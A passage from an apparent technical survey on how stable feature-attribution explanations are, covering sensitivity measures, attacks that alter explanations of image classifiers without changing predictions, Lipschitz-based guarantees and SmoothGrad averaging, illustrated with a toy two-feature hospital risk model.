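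If each reading can instead vary independently by up to 0.2, the neighbourhood is a box and the chance stays at 25%. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola defined their estimate on a ball but searched a box, because a box is easier to optimise over. The two are not interchangeable, because in an image of 784 pixels, a box that allows each pixel to change by 0.1 has corners 2.8 away from the centre, far outside a ball of radius 0.1.

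### Same prediction, same scale

Researchers differ in how strictly they define "the same prediction". Ghorbani and colleagues required only the same label. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, kept the whole vector of class probabilities nearly constant. Requiring only the same label is a loose condition. Under it, if a hospital calls every risk score below 1 "low risk", patients with scores of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same prediction.

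Discarding neighbours with a different label also leaves one kind of failure untested. Huang and colleagues search separately for neighbours that have a different label but a similar explanation (correlation above 0.6). The constant attribution $(0, 1)$ from the hospital software fails this test if any neighbour has a different label. In their experiments on 100 handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, did best when the label stayed the same. When the label changed, the methods performed similarly, though layer-wise relevance propagation did slightly better.

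Normalising attributions prevents a method from looking robust only because its scores are small. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) scales every attribution to length 1 before computing max-sensitivity. In the two-feature model with only the temperature varying, this lowers the gradient's max-sensitivity at a radius of 0.2 from 2 to 1.79. For Integrated Gradients with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, it lowers max-sensitivity from 0.2 to 0, because every non-zero attribution is a multiple of $(1, 0)$ and is scaled to $(1, 0)$. If a patient's temperature score triples from 0.1 to 0.3, the explanation then appears unchanged. Someone who relies on the size of the scores therefore also needs the unnormalised figure.

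### Three ways to search

Random sampling requires only the ability to compute explanations, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of samples. It does not use the results from earlier samples to choose later ones.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, a black-box method that fits a statistical model to the ratios found so far and uses it to pick the next input to try. They allowed 200 explanations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. On handwritten digits, small changes affected every method, LIME most. They found methods that work by perturbing the input less stable than gradient-based ones. The lower limit for LIME and SHAP cannot explain this, because a shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum ratio, which makes a method look more stable.

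LIME's own randomness might explain part of it. *SAM* (2020), a study of how attributions depend on their settings, changed only LIME's random seed and found that maps of the same image had similarity scores well below 1. When an explainer is random in this way, the estimate is not a lower bound on sensitivity to the input. If two runs on the same input differ by 0.05 and a neighbour is 0.001 away, randomness alone can contribute a ratio of 50. An auditor can fix the seed, or measure the difference between runs on the unchanged input and report it next to the estimate.

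The same kind of search produced the bull mastiff photograph described earlier, where the probability of the predicted class moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched only a few photographs of this size because of the computation required. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so 200 trials explore very little of the neighbourhood, and far worse neighbours may exist.

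Gradient-based search moves the input in the direction that changes the explanation fastest. For a gradient explanation, that direction depends on the model's second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. At $(0.1, 0)$ in the two-feature model, the search has no sign that there is a kink nearby. Both Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU during the search with softplus,

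$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right),$$

a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. They then tested the inputs they found on the original network.

In the two-feature model, softplus turns the temperature score into $\tanh(\beta x_1/2)$. At $x_1 = 0.1$ its slope is 3.9 for $\beta = 10$ but only 0.009 for $\beta = 100$. A small $\beta$ therefore helps the search find the kink from further away, while a large $\beta$ keeps the smoothed model closer to the real one. Dombrowski and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during most of their searches, which worked slightly better than keeping it fixed.

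### Early attacks and random noise

In 2017, Ghorbani and colleagues ran gradient-based searches on 512 photographs that a small image classifier, SqueezeNet, had labelled correctly. Each pixel value could change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. One search lowered the importance scores of the originally top-ranked pixels, and another moved the importance map's centre of mass as far as possible. A third shifted importance towards a chosen region, such as a cloud above a lorry, while the classifier still recognised the lorry.

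For comparison, they also randomly added or subtracted 8 at every pixel. Even this left less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in common, on average, for gradient explanations, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The first two searches did far more damage than the random noise. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

Two years later, Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose the new explanation. Given a target attribution $\phi_t$, they looked for an input $x'$ that minimises

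$$\|\phi(x') - \phi_t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $g$ is the vector of outputs and $\gamma$ sets how strongly to penalise a change in it. They ran this on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, using the attribution of an unrelated photograph as the target. The manipulated explanations closely resembled their targets. No classification changed, and the median change in the output vector was about 0.001. In one example the explanation of a photograph became an image of the words "this explanation was manipulated". The search had no fixed radius, so these results show what an attacker can do but do not provide max-sensitivity values for comparing methods.

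A simple model shows why a directed change does so much more than noise. Let the output be $s(w \cdot x)$, where $s$ is a smooth curve and $w$ a vector of weights. To first order, a small change $\delta$ in the input alters every score in the gradient explanation by the same proportion,

$$(w \cdot \delta)\,\frac{s''(w \cdot x)}{s'(w \cdot x)}.$$

If each feature can change by at most $\epsilon$, the worst $\delta$ gives every feature the sign of its weight, which makes $w \cdot \delta$ equal to $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. With random signs, most of the terms cancel, and the typical size of $w \cdot \delta$ is only $\epsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. When all $d$ weights are equal in size, the worst case is $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the typical random one, or nearly 390 times for the 224-by-224 colour image. Ghorbani and colleagues give the worst-case part of this calculation. They add that in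 such a simple model the same change also changes the prediction most, but in deeper networks the direction that most changes the explanation can differ from the one that most changes the prediction, which makes it possible to change an explanation drastically without changing the label.

They attribute the difference between the two maps to the network rather than to the explanation methods, because the gradient correctly describes the network at both inputs. Kiourti and colleagues avoid attacks altogether in their measure, because attack results also depend on how well the model resists them.

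### The worst case and the typical case

Huang and colleagues measured how much random sampling misses. Their alternative is a genetic algorithm, which needs no access to the model's internals. It starts with 1,000 random neighbours and favours those whose explanations have changed most. It then exchanges half of the features between pairs, alters some values at random, and repeats this for 500 rounds. Neighbours whose label has changed get a negative score, so they tend to die out. Both searches used half a million samples per input, and the results are averages over 100 inputs:

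| Data | Max-sensitivity, random | Max-sensitivity, genetic | Local Lipschitz, random | Local Lipschitz, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 15.2 | 36.1 | 2.8 | 13.7 |
| Small photographs | 38.5 | 328.1 | 40.2 | 314.9 |
| Faces | 11.3 | 192.2 | 3.6 | 65.6 |

Random sampling understated max-sensitivity by a factor of 2.4 to 17, and the local Lipschitz value by a factor of 5 to 18. The true gaps may be larger, since the genetic algorithm's values are also lower bounds.

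Someone worried about sensor noise rather than an attacker will find it more useful to know how often the explanation fails. Huang and colleagues estimate the probability that a random neighbour keeps its label but has an explanation whose correlation with the original explanation is below 0.4. Plain sampling rarely finds such neighbours when this probability is tiny, so they use subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one neighbour in ten passes a first threshold of change, one in ten of those passes a stricter one, and so on for five thresholds, the probability is $10^{-5}$. After each threshold, the method generates new neighbours by making small random moves from those that passed.

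The typical probability that random noise would produce an unstable explanation was about 45% for small photographs, five in a million for digits and two in a hundred trillion for faces. The table shows that unstable explanations exist for the faces, but random noise would almost never produce one.

For digits, Huang and colleagues report that subset simulation needed 15,000 samples where plain sampling would need 11.3 million. The 15,000 seems to leave out the 250 random moves used to produce each new sample, and each move requires another explanation. Counting them brings the total to as much as 3.75 million, which is a third of the number for plain sampling instead of under a hundredth. For faces, subset simulation needs far fewer explanations even with the moves counted, because plain sampling would need almost $10^{15}$ samples.

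### When random noise looks like an attack

The measure of change can also make an explanation look more fragile than it is. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, report that under common measures such as top-$k$ intersection, a random perturbation can look as strong as a deliberate attack. This happens because these measures compare attributions pixel by pixel. If every important pixel moves one place to the right, the overlap can fall sharply although a viewer would see the same region highlighted. This probably explains part of the low overlap that Ghorbani and colleagues found under random noise, since they also observed that the noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. Their directed attacks were still far stronger by the same measure, so noise does not match an attack in every setting.

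Kamath and colleagues propose counting near misses. Let $S$ and $T$ be the sets of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels before and after the change, and let $N_w(S)$ be all pixels within $w$ rows and columns of a pixel in $S$. Their locality-sensitive measures, called LENS, are

$$\frac{|N_w(S) \cap T|}{k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}.$$

The first measure is the share of new top pixels that lie close to an old one, and the second is the share of old top pixels that lie close to a new one. For one attacked photograph of a flower, plain overlap was 0.14. The two measures were 0.25 and 0.37 with $w = 1$, and 0.40 and 0.62 with $w = 2$. On handwritten digits attacked by Ghorbani and colleagues' method, the second measure was above 90% with $w = 1$, while plain overlap was near 40%.

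The 90% is less impressive than it looks because unrelated attributions can also get a high LENS score. A digit image has only 784 pixels, and Kamath and colleagues used $k = 100$. Two unrelated sets of 100 randomly scattered pixels would have a plain overlap of about 13% but a LENS score of about 70%, because the windows around the pixels cover most of the image. Real attributions form clusters, which cover less, so the appropriate baseline is probably lower than 70%. A study that uses LENS should still report the score for unrelated attributions. LENS also requires features with meaningful positions, such as pixels, so it does not suit the columns of a credit application.

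### Combining inputs and reporting the settings

The last step can hide instability that the search has found. Suppose patients' temperatures are spread evenly from 1 degree below normal to 1 degree above. At a radius of 0.2, one patient in five is close enough to the kink for the explanation to reverse. The mean max-sensitivity is 0.4, the median is 0 and the maximum is 2. Klein and colleagues use medians to rank methods because the raw scores can be extremely skewed, but a hospital that saw only the median would think the gradient explanation was perfectly stable. It would learn more from the share of patients whose explanation can change by more than a tolerable amount. In this example, that share is 20%.

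Published settings vary so widely that their results are hard to compare:

| Study | Neighbourhood | Search | Effort per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | Each feature within 0.1 | Bayesian optimisation | 200 explanations; 40 for LIME and SHAP |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Each pixel within 8 of 255 | Gradient-based | 300 steps |
| *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* | Radius 0.1 | Random | 50 samples |
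| Huang and colleagues | Radius 0.03 for small photographs | Genetic algorithm | 500,000 samples |

At the low end, *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) used 10 samples for each robustness measure. VARSHAP is a variant of SHAP that scores a feature by how much fixing its value reduces the variance of the output nearby. The study took its settings from earlier work and then tuned them to get an appropriate spread of scores. Some tuning is reasonable, because a measure that gives every method a 0 cannot rank them. But the two-feature model scores 0 at one radius and 2 at another, so tuning the spread can also affect which method ranks first. VARSHAP ranked well ahead of LIME on the local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity, and well behind it on relative input stability.

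Repeating the test at several radii shows whether a ranking depends on the radius chosen. Increasing the number of samples is a weaker check. If the maximum keeps rising, the search has not finished, but a maximum that stays flat is little evidence that it has. For the patient with 100 readings, random sampling in the ball would most likely return 0 with 10, 1,000 or 500,000 samples, although the true value is 2.

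## What the smoothness of the model guarantees about its explanations

A search can miss the worst neighbour, so finding only small changes in an explanation never proves that it is robust. A proof has to rest on a known property of the model, usually its smoothness. Two kinds of smoothness matter here and are easy to confuse. If the model is Lipschitz, its gradient has limited length, which limits how fast its output can change. To limit how fast a gradient explanation can change, the gradient itself must be Lipschitz, which means that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is limited in size.

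### A Lipschitz model and a Lipschitz gradient

To see how far a gradient explanation can move, follow it along the straight line from an input $x$ to a neighbour $x'$. If $f$ has a continuous Hessian $H$, then

$$\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) = \int_0^1 H\big(x + t(x' - x)\big)\,(x' - x)\,dt,$$

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \max_{z} \|H(z)\|\;\|x' - x\|,$$

where $z$ ranges over the line and $\|H(z)\|$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian at $z$. Max-sensitivity within a radius $r$ is therefore at most $r$ times the largest $\|H\|$ in the ball.

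The two-feature model meets the first condition, with $L \approx 1.12$. It fails the second because its gradient jumps at the kink, where the Hessian does not exist. An auditor who computes the Hessian at $(0.1, 0)$ gets zero and might conclude that the explanation is fixed.

Replacing ReLU with softplus makes the bound usable. With $\beta = 10$, the temperature score becomes $\tanh(5x_1)$, whose slope never exceeds 5. For a radius of 0.2, the bound is then 1, close to the actual max-sensitivity of 0.92 at $(0.1, 0)$. With $\beta = 100$, the slope can reach 50 and the bound rises to 10, which is useless because the score can never change by more than 2.

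If a model has Lipschitz constant $L$, every gradient has length at most $L$, so two gradient explanations can differ by at most $2L$. In the two-feature model, this bound is 2.24 and the actual jump is 2. The bound limits max-sensitivity but not the local Lipschitz value.

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, blur this distinction. They call an attribution method $(\lambda, \delta)$-locally robust at $x$ if its local Lipschitz value within $\delta$ is at most $\lambda$, and globally robust if the same limit holds at every distance. Their first theorem says that for a gradient explanation $\lambda$ is $O(L)$, meaning at most proportional to the model's local Lipschitz constant. What the proof delivers is

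$$\lambda \le \frac{2L}{\|x - x^*\|},$$

where $x^*$ is the worst neighbour. For the patient at $(0.1, 0)$ this gives about 22, close to the true value of 20, but for the patient at $(0.001, 0)$ it gives over 2,000. No fixed multiple of $L$ covers every patient, so the theorem does not rule out jumps.

Their Hessian condition is the one that bounds the change in the explanation, but only approximately. The bound is $\delta$ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian at $x$ alone, which they describe as a first-order approximation. For the softplus model with $\beta = 10$, it predicts a change of at most 0.79 within 0.2 of the patient, slightly below the actual 0.92. With $\beta = 100$, it predicts at most 0.002, but the actual change is 2. To guarantee the bound, the condition must use the largest absolute eigenvalue over the whole ball, which is much harder to compute.

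### When an attack on one method works on another

Attacking a gradient explanation takes much less computation than attacking Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, which both need many gradients for every explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether an attack on the gradient explanation would also change explanations from other methods. They altered 200 photographs to change the gradient explanations of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and then applied the other methods to the altered photographs. The Integrated Gradients explanations changed considerably more than those from SmoothGrad or a variant that averages over uniform noise.

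Such an attack would fail in the two-feature model, because Integrated Gradients gives $(0.1, 0)$ on both sides of the kink. It succeeds if the kink runs along the path from the baseline. Suppose a risk score is the absolute difference between blood-pressure readings in the two arms, $|x_1 - x_2|$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. Patients at $(1.01, 1)$ and $(1, 1.01)$ both have a risk of 0.01. For the first, the gradient is $(1, -1)$ all along the path, so Integrated Gradients gives $(1.01, -1)$. For the second, the gradient is $(-1, 1)$ and the attribution is $(-1, 1.01)$. A Lipschitz model is therefore not enough to make Integrated Gradients stable either. A Lipschitz gradient is enough on a bounded set of inputs, according to earlier work cited in *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and the Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models* (Simpson, Millar and colleagues, 2024).

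Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks are less likely to transfer when the model's surface is smooth. Their experiment used one ordinarily trained network and varied only the explanation method, so it is direct evidence about averaged explanations but not about networks trained to be smooth. The result plausibly extends to such networks, because SmoothGrad is the gradient of a blurred copy of the model.

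### Methods that remove features

SHAP with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives the two blood-pressure patients $(0.01, 0)$ and $(0, 0.01)$, which is a change no larger than the change in the input. Like occlusion, SHAP uses no derivatives, only the model's outputs with features removed. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved that for such methods a Lipschitz model is enough:

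$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2 \le g \cdot h \cdot \|x - x'\|_2.$$

The factor $g$ depends on how the method removes features and $h$ on how it combines the outputs. With $d$ features, the values are:

| Choice | Factor |
|---|---|
| Replace removed features with fixed baseline values | $g = L$ |
| Replace them with values drawn from the data, ignoring the features that remain | $g = L$ |
| Replace them with values drawn from the data, given the features that remain | $g = L + 2BM$ |
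| Combine as in SHAP, or remove one feature at a time as in occlusion | $h = 2\sqrt{d}$ |
| Average the output over random masks that keep the feature (a method called RISE) | $h = \sqrt{d}$ |

For a fixed baseline, the proof starts by replacing the same features of $x$ and $x'$ with the same values. This cannot increase the distance between the inputs, so the model's outputs still differ by at most $L\|x - x'\|$. An occlusion score is the output with a feature minus the output without it, and a SHAP score is a weighted average of such differences. Each output in a difference changes by at most $L\|x - x'\|$, so a score changes by at most $2L\|x - x'\|$ and a vector of $d$ scores by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L\|x - x'\|$.

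The extra term $2BM$ appears when the replacement values depend on the features that remain, because a small change in those features then also changes the replacements. $B$ is the largest absolute output, and $M$ limits how fast the distribution of replacements shifts as the remaining features change. For two standard normal features and an output between 0 and 1, the formula of Lin and colleagues adds nothing to $L$ if the features are independent, 3.1 at a correlation of 0.9, 10 at 0.99, and an infinite amount at 1. In their simulations, sensitivity rose with correlation but stayed finite at 1, so part of the increase in the bound comes from the proof technique.

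In return, drawing replacements this way means the attribution no longer depends on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. Lin and colleagues compare two logistic regressions with weights $(5, 0, 3, 1)$ and $(0, 5, 3, 1)$ on data whose first two features are always equal. The two models make identical predictions on all such data, but they get identical attributions only if the replacements keep those two features equal.

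Lin and colleagues show that $h$ is $2\sqrt{d}$ for every linear method that keeps each score between the feature's smallest and largest contributions. Changing how such a method combines outputs would therefore not help much, and the main thing to improve is the model's own constant. They also call their bounds conservative. In the two-feature model, the bound for SHAP is $2\sqrt{2} \times 1.12 \approx 3.2$, but the true constant is 1. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $h$ alone is 776.

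### Guarantees for most pairs of inputs

A global constant has to cover the worst pair of inputs anywhere, including pairs that never occur. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, ask instead what share of nearby pairs behaves well. They draw $x$ and $x'$ from the data and call a model probabilistically Lipschitz, with constant $L$ at radius $r$, if

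$$P\big(|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\|x - x'\| \;\big|\; \|x - x'\| \le r\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The corresponding property of an explanation method is its astuteness,

$$A_{r,\lambda} = P\big(\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le \lambda\|x - x'\| \;\big|\; \|x - x'\| \le r\big).$$

Suppose patients' temperatures are spread evenly from 1 degree below normal to 1 degree above, and the second reading is the same for everyone. Among pairs of patients within 0.2 degrees of each other, 5.3% lie on opposite sides of normal. The astuteness of the gradient explanation is therefore 94.7% for every $\lambda$ below 10. It rises to 98.7% at $\lambda = 20$ but never reaches 100%, because two patients on opposite sides of the kink can be arbitrarily close to each other. SHAP with a baseline of zero reaches 100% at $\lambda = 1$.

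The theorems of Khan and colleagues have the same constants as the removal-based bound. If the model is probabilistically Lipschitz with probability $1 - \alpha$, methods that remove one feature at a time have an astuteness of at least $1 - \alpha$ at $\lambda = 2\sqrt{d}\,L$. These methods include occlusion and CXPlain, which trains a second model to estimate the effect of each removal. SHAP has an astuteness of at least $1 - \beta$ at the same $\lambda$, where $\beta$ is at least as large as $\alpha$. For RISE, $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{d}\,L$, but the proof covers only $\alpha = 0$.

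When inputs with features set to zero are rare in the data, smoothness on the data barely constrains the model's output on them, yet SHAP constantly runs the model on such inputs. This leaves a gap in Khan and colleagues' argument that $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ when these inputs are rare. Suppose every patient's pulse is between 50 and 150 and the model is smooth over that range, but when the pulse is set to 0, the model's output jumps at normal temperature. No pair of real patients shows the jump, so $\alpha = 0$. Yet the pulse's SHAP and occlusion scores both jump between two patients on either side of normal temperature. The theorems are guaranteed to hold only if the model is also smooth on the masked inputs, as a global Lipschitz constant ensures.

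The experiments covered seven datasets, four classifiers and three explanation methods. In all 84 combinations, measured astuteness was above the predicted minimum. The average gap ranged from 0.003 to 0.761 on a scale of 0 to 1, so the predicted minimum was sometimes nearly exact but sometimes too low to be of much use. In a separate test, Khan and colleagues trained versions of a four-layer network with a strong limit, a weak limit or no limit on the Lipschitz constant. Explanations of the strongly limited network reached an astuteness of 1 at smaller values of $\lambda$. Oddly, Khan and colleagues set the radius to the median distance between training points. Half of all pairs then count as close, so the experiments provide little evidence about small changes to one input.

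A smooth model does not guarantee smooth explanations if the explanation method is itself discontinuous. Khan and colleagues give the example of LIME on tabular data, which can sort each feature into bins before fitting its linear model. Two patients whose features fall in the same bins get the same explanation, but two almost identical patients on either side of a bin edge can get completely different ones, regardless of the model.

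### The arbitrary constant in astuteness

Astuteness depends on $\lambda$, and nobody has an obvious value to use. In the example above, the gradient scores 94.7% and SHAP almost nothing at $\lambda = 0.5$, while at $\lambda = 1$ SHAP overtakes it with 100%. Simpson and colleagues try to remove the choice with normalised astuteness, which has three steps:

1. Raise $\lambda$ for each explanation method until its astuteness reaches 1.
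2. Divide the $\lambda$ axis by that final value, so that every curve ends at 1.
3. Take the area under the curve. A larger area is supposed to mean a more robust method.

This does remove the arbitrary constant, and the result no longer depends on the scale of the scores. But the measure has a serious flaw, which a little algebra exposes. Let $R$ be the ratio of change in explanation to change in input for a random nearby pair. The final $\lambda$ is the largest ratio, $R_{\max}$, and the area works out as

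$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[R]}{R_{\max}}.$$

The score therefore rises when the worst pair gets worse and everything else stays nearly the same. If the two closest patients on opposite sides of normal temperature are 0.001 degrees apart, the gradient explanation, which reverses at the kink, has a maximum ratio of 2,000 and an average of about 1.05. Its score is 0.9995, which rates it as almost perfectly robust. SHAP changes at a steady rate, with a maximum of 1 and an average of 0.97, and scores 0.03.

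In the experiments of Simpson and colleagues, SHAP scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on handwritten digits and Integrated Gradients about 0.7. Given the formula, this could mean that SHAP is more stable, or that a few of its pairs are far worse than the rest. For a two-layer ReLU network on one small problem, the paper also gives SHAP scores of 0.99, 0.78 and 0.62 in different places, and the lowest is below the 0.76 printed beside it for Integrated Gradients. It would be better to put the attributions on a common scale and then plot the whole astuteness curve against the original $\lambda$.

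Simpson and colleagues also extend the astuteness bounds to Integrated Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad. All three bounds divide by the smallest distance between any two points, so they grow without limit as the data become denser. The proof of Wang and colleagues' first theorem in effect makes the same division. The LIME proof has a further problem, because it bounds the fitted linear model's predictions, while the attribution consists of the model's coefficients.

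### Robust predictions and robust explanations

A model whose predictions withstand attack may still have explanations that do not, though many researchers have assumed otherwise. Their assumption has some basis, since Wang and colleagues point out that shrinking the longest gradient near an input limits both how far the output can move and how much the gradient can change. But within that shared limit, either one can still change without the other.

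Suppose the hospital calls a risk score above 1 "high". The patient at $(0.1, 0)$ is 0.8 away from the nearest high-risk input, so the prediction is very robust, but a change of just over 0.1 in the input can reverse the explanation. Conversely, the model $100\,x_1$ has the same gradient explanation everywhere, but an error of 0.01 in $x_1$ changes its output by 1.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, looked for such a separation in real networks. They measured the robustness of predictions by adversarial accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack. For explanations, they attacked each image to make its explanation resemble that of another image, and counted a larger remaining distance between the two explanations as more robust.

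Training on attacked images initially seemed to confirm the common belief. As Chen and colleagues increased the emphasis on adversarial accuracy for a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it rose from 0 to 35%. The remaining distance nearly doubled, from 6.2 to 11.6 (in units of $10^{-7}$). They then added a term to the training loss that either penalised or rewarded changes in the explanation under random noise:

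| Training of the small network | Adversarial accuracy | Distance before attack | Distance after attack | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 10.4 | 6.2 | 60% |
| On attacked images | 35.1% | 16.9 | 6.9 | 41% |
| The same, penalising changes in the explanation | 35.3% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 36% |
| The same, rewarding changes in the explanation | 34.9% | 19.0 | 7.6 | 40% |

Adversarial accuracy hardly changed while the remaining distance varied sixfold, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are not strongly correlated. The conclusion is probably right, but their measure is a poor way to reach it. As they acknowledge, most of the difference existed before the attack. Shrinking all the scores can satisfy a penalty on changes in the explanation, but it also brings all explanations closer together. The penalised network then ranks as the least robust on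 this measure, although it was trained to make its explanations change less under noise.

The share of the original distance that remains is less affected by scale. It is nearly constant across the three networks trained on attacked images, so the added term had less effect than it seems. But the same column contains better evidence against a strong link between robust predictions and robust explanations. Training on attacked images raised adversarial accuracy in both the small network and the larger ResNet-18, yet the share fell from 60% to 41% in the small network and rose from 44% to 68% in ResNet-18. So an auditor who knows that a model's predictions are robust still has to test its explanations.

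### How loose the computed constants are

All these guarantees require a value for $L$. Computing it exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. *ExLipBaB* (2026) gives an exact algorithm for piecewise linear networks, such as ReLU networks, but without further work it would probably not scale beyond the smallest convolutional networks.

The quicker alternative is to multiply the layers' constants, but this can overestimate the constant of the whole model. The two-feature model can be written as a ReLU network with four hidden units, for $x_1$, $-x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_2$. Its first layer has constant $\sqrt{2}$ and its output layer has constant $\sqrt{2.5}$. The product is 2.24, exactly twice the true value, because it allows both units of a pair to be active at once, which can't happen. Such errors multiply with depth. The bound also grows quickly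 in residual networks, which add each module's input back to its output. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the bound for one module as 1 plus the constant of its inner part. Fifty modules with inner constants of only 0.5 therefore have a bound of $1.5^{50}$, or over 600 million.

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, compared the product with the largest local constant that a gradient-based search could find. Their networks were ResNet-110, an ordinary residual network, and LiResNet, which its designers built to have a small constant:

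| Network | Noise added in training | Local estimate | Product of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | none | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110 | none | 235 | 23 billion |
| ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 132 billion |

For the ordinary ResNet-110, the local estimate and the product differ by a factor of 100 million. Training with noise made the network about 60 times smoother by the local estimate but raised the product, so the product cannot be used even to rank the two versions by smoothness. The local estimate comes from a search, so it cannot replace the product in a proof.

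Designing the network to have a small Lipschitz constant closes the gap but can reduce accuracy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that a language model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary model required a bound of $10^{264}$.

Lipschitz constants this large make the guarantee for SHAP vacuous. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, two SHAP attributions differ by at most $2\sqrt{d}$ anyway, so the removal-based bound adds information only for input changes smaller than $1/L$. For ResNet-110 with the product bound, $1/L$ is about $4 \times 10^{-11}$, whereas one brightness step in a single pixel is 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. A certified local constant near the input would not be enough either, because SHAP also evaluates the model on masked copies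 that lie far from the input. The gradient explanation of an ordinary ReLU network generally has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a guarantee requires changing either the explanation or the network.

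## Averaging explanations over nearby inputs

Averaging changes the explanation without changing the network. The best-known method is SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) developed because gradient explanations of photographs tend to look like scattered dots. They suspected that the derivatives fluctuate too quickly for any single one to mean much. To check, they moved a photograph very slightly towards a noisy copy that a person couldn't distinguish from the original, and tracked the derivative for one pixel. The derivative changed considerably along the way, although the network classified every intermediate image correctly.

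SmoothGrad has four steps:

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$ and a number of samples $n$.
2. Make $n$ copies of the input, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature.
3. Compute the gradient explanation of each copy.
4. Average the results feature by feature.

As a formula, with $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for vectors of standard Gaussian noise,

$$\hat\phi_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \sigma z_i).$$

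Smilkov and colleagues recommend a $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range between the smallest and largest input values. They saw little change in the pictures beyond 50 samples. They judged both by eye because they had no correct explanation to compare with, and they add that the best noise level differs between images. The same averaging works with other methods, such as Integrated Gradients.

### The gradient of a blurred model

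With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of another model. Define the blurred model $f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x + \sigma Z)]$, the average output over noisy copies of $x$. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x + \sigma Z)].$$

This holds for any Lipschitz model, including a ReLU network. In the two-feature model, a noisy copy has a temperature slope of $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which side of the kink it lands. The averaged score is $2\Phi(x_1/\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. For the patient at $(0.1, 0)$, more noise has the following effects:

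| Noise level σ | Temperature score | Max-sensitivity, radius 0.2 | Local Lipschitz value, radius 0.2 | Risk score in the blurred model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 10.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 3.9 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

At $\sigma = 1$ the explanation is about $(0.08, 0.5)$ and both measures of change have fallen by more than 90%. But this explanation is the gradient of the blurred model, which gives the patient a risk of 0.80, while the hospital's model gives 0.1. The blurred model gives a high risk because most of the noisy copies have a marked fever or chill.

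The temperature score still has opposite signs at $(0.1, 0)$ and $(-0.1, 0)$ at every noise level. Averaging only brings the two scores closer to zero, so part of the improvement in max-sensitivity is a change of scale. If we scale every attribution to length 1, averaging at $\sigma = 1$ reduces max-sensitivity from 1.79 to 0.31, a proportional drop about half as large as the one without scaling.

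Some variants average the absolute values or squares of the gradients, and the identity then fails because opposite slopes no longer cancel. In the two-feature model, the absolute version gives scores of $(1, 0.5)$ and the squared version, SmoothGrad-Squared, gives $(1, 0.25)$, at every noise level and for every patient. Both rank temperature first, whereas the signed average at $\sigma = 1$ ranks it second.

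Smilkov and colleagues found that taking absolute values of the gradients gave clearer pictures when explaining photographs. The gradients are negative for a dark ball on a light background and positive for a light ball on a dark one, so their sign is little evidence of whether the ball matters. They consider the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white. Software that displays absolute values should state whether it takes them before or after averaging, since for this patient taking them before gives 1 and taking them after gives 0.08.

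### The same explanation from a linear fit

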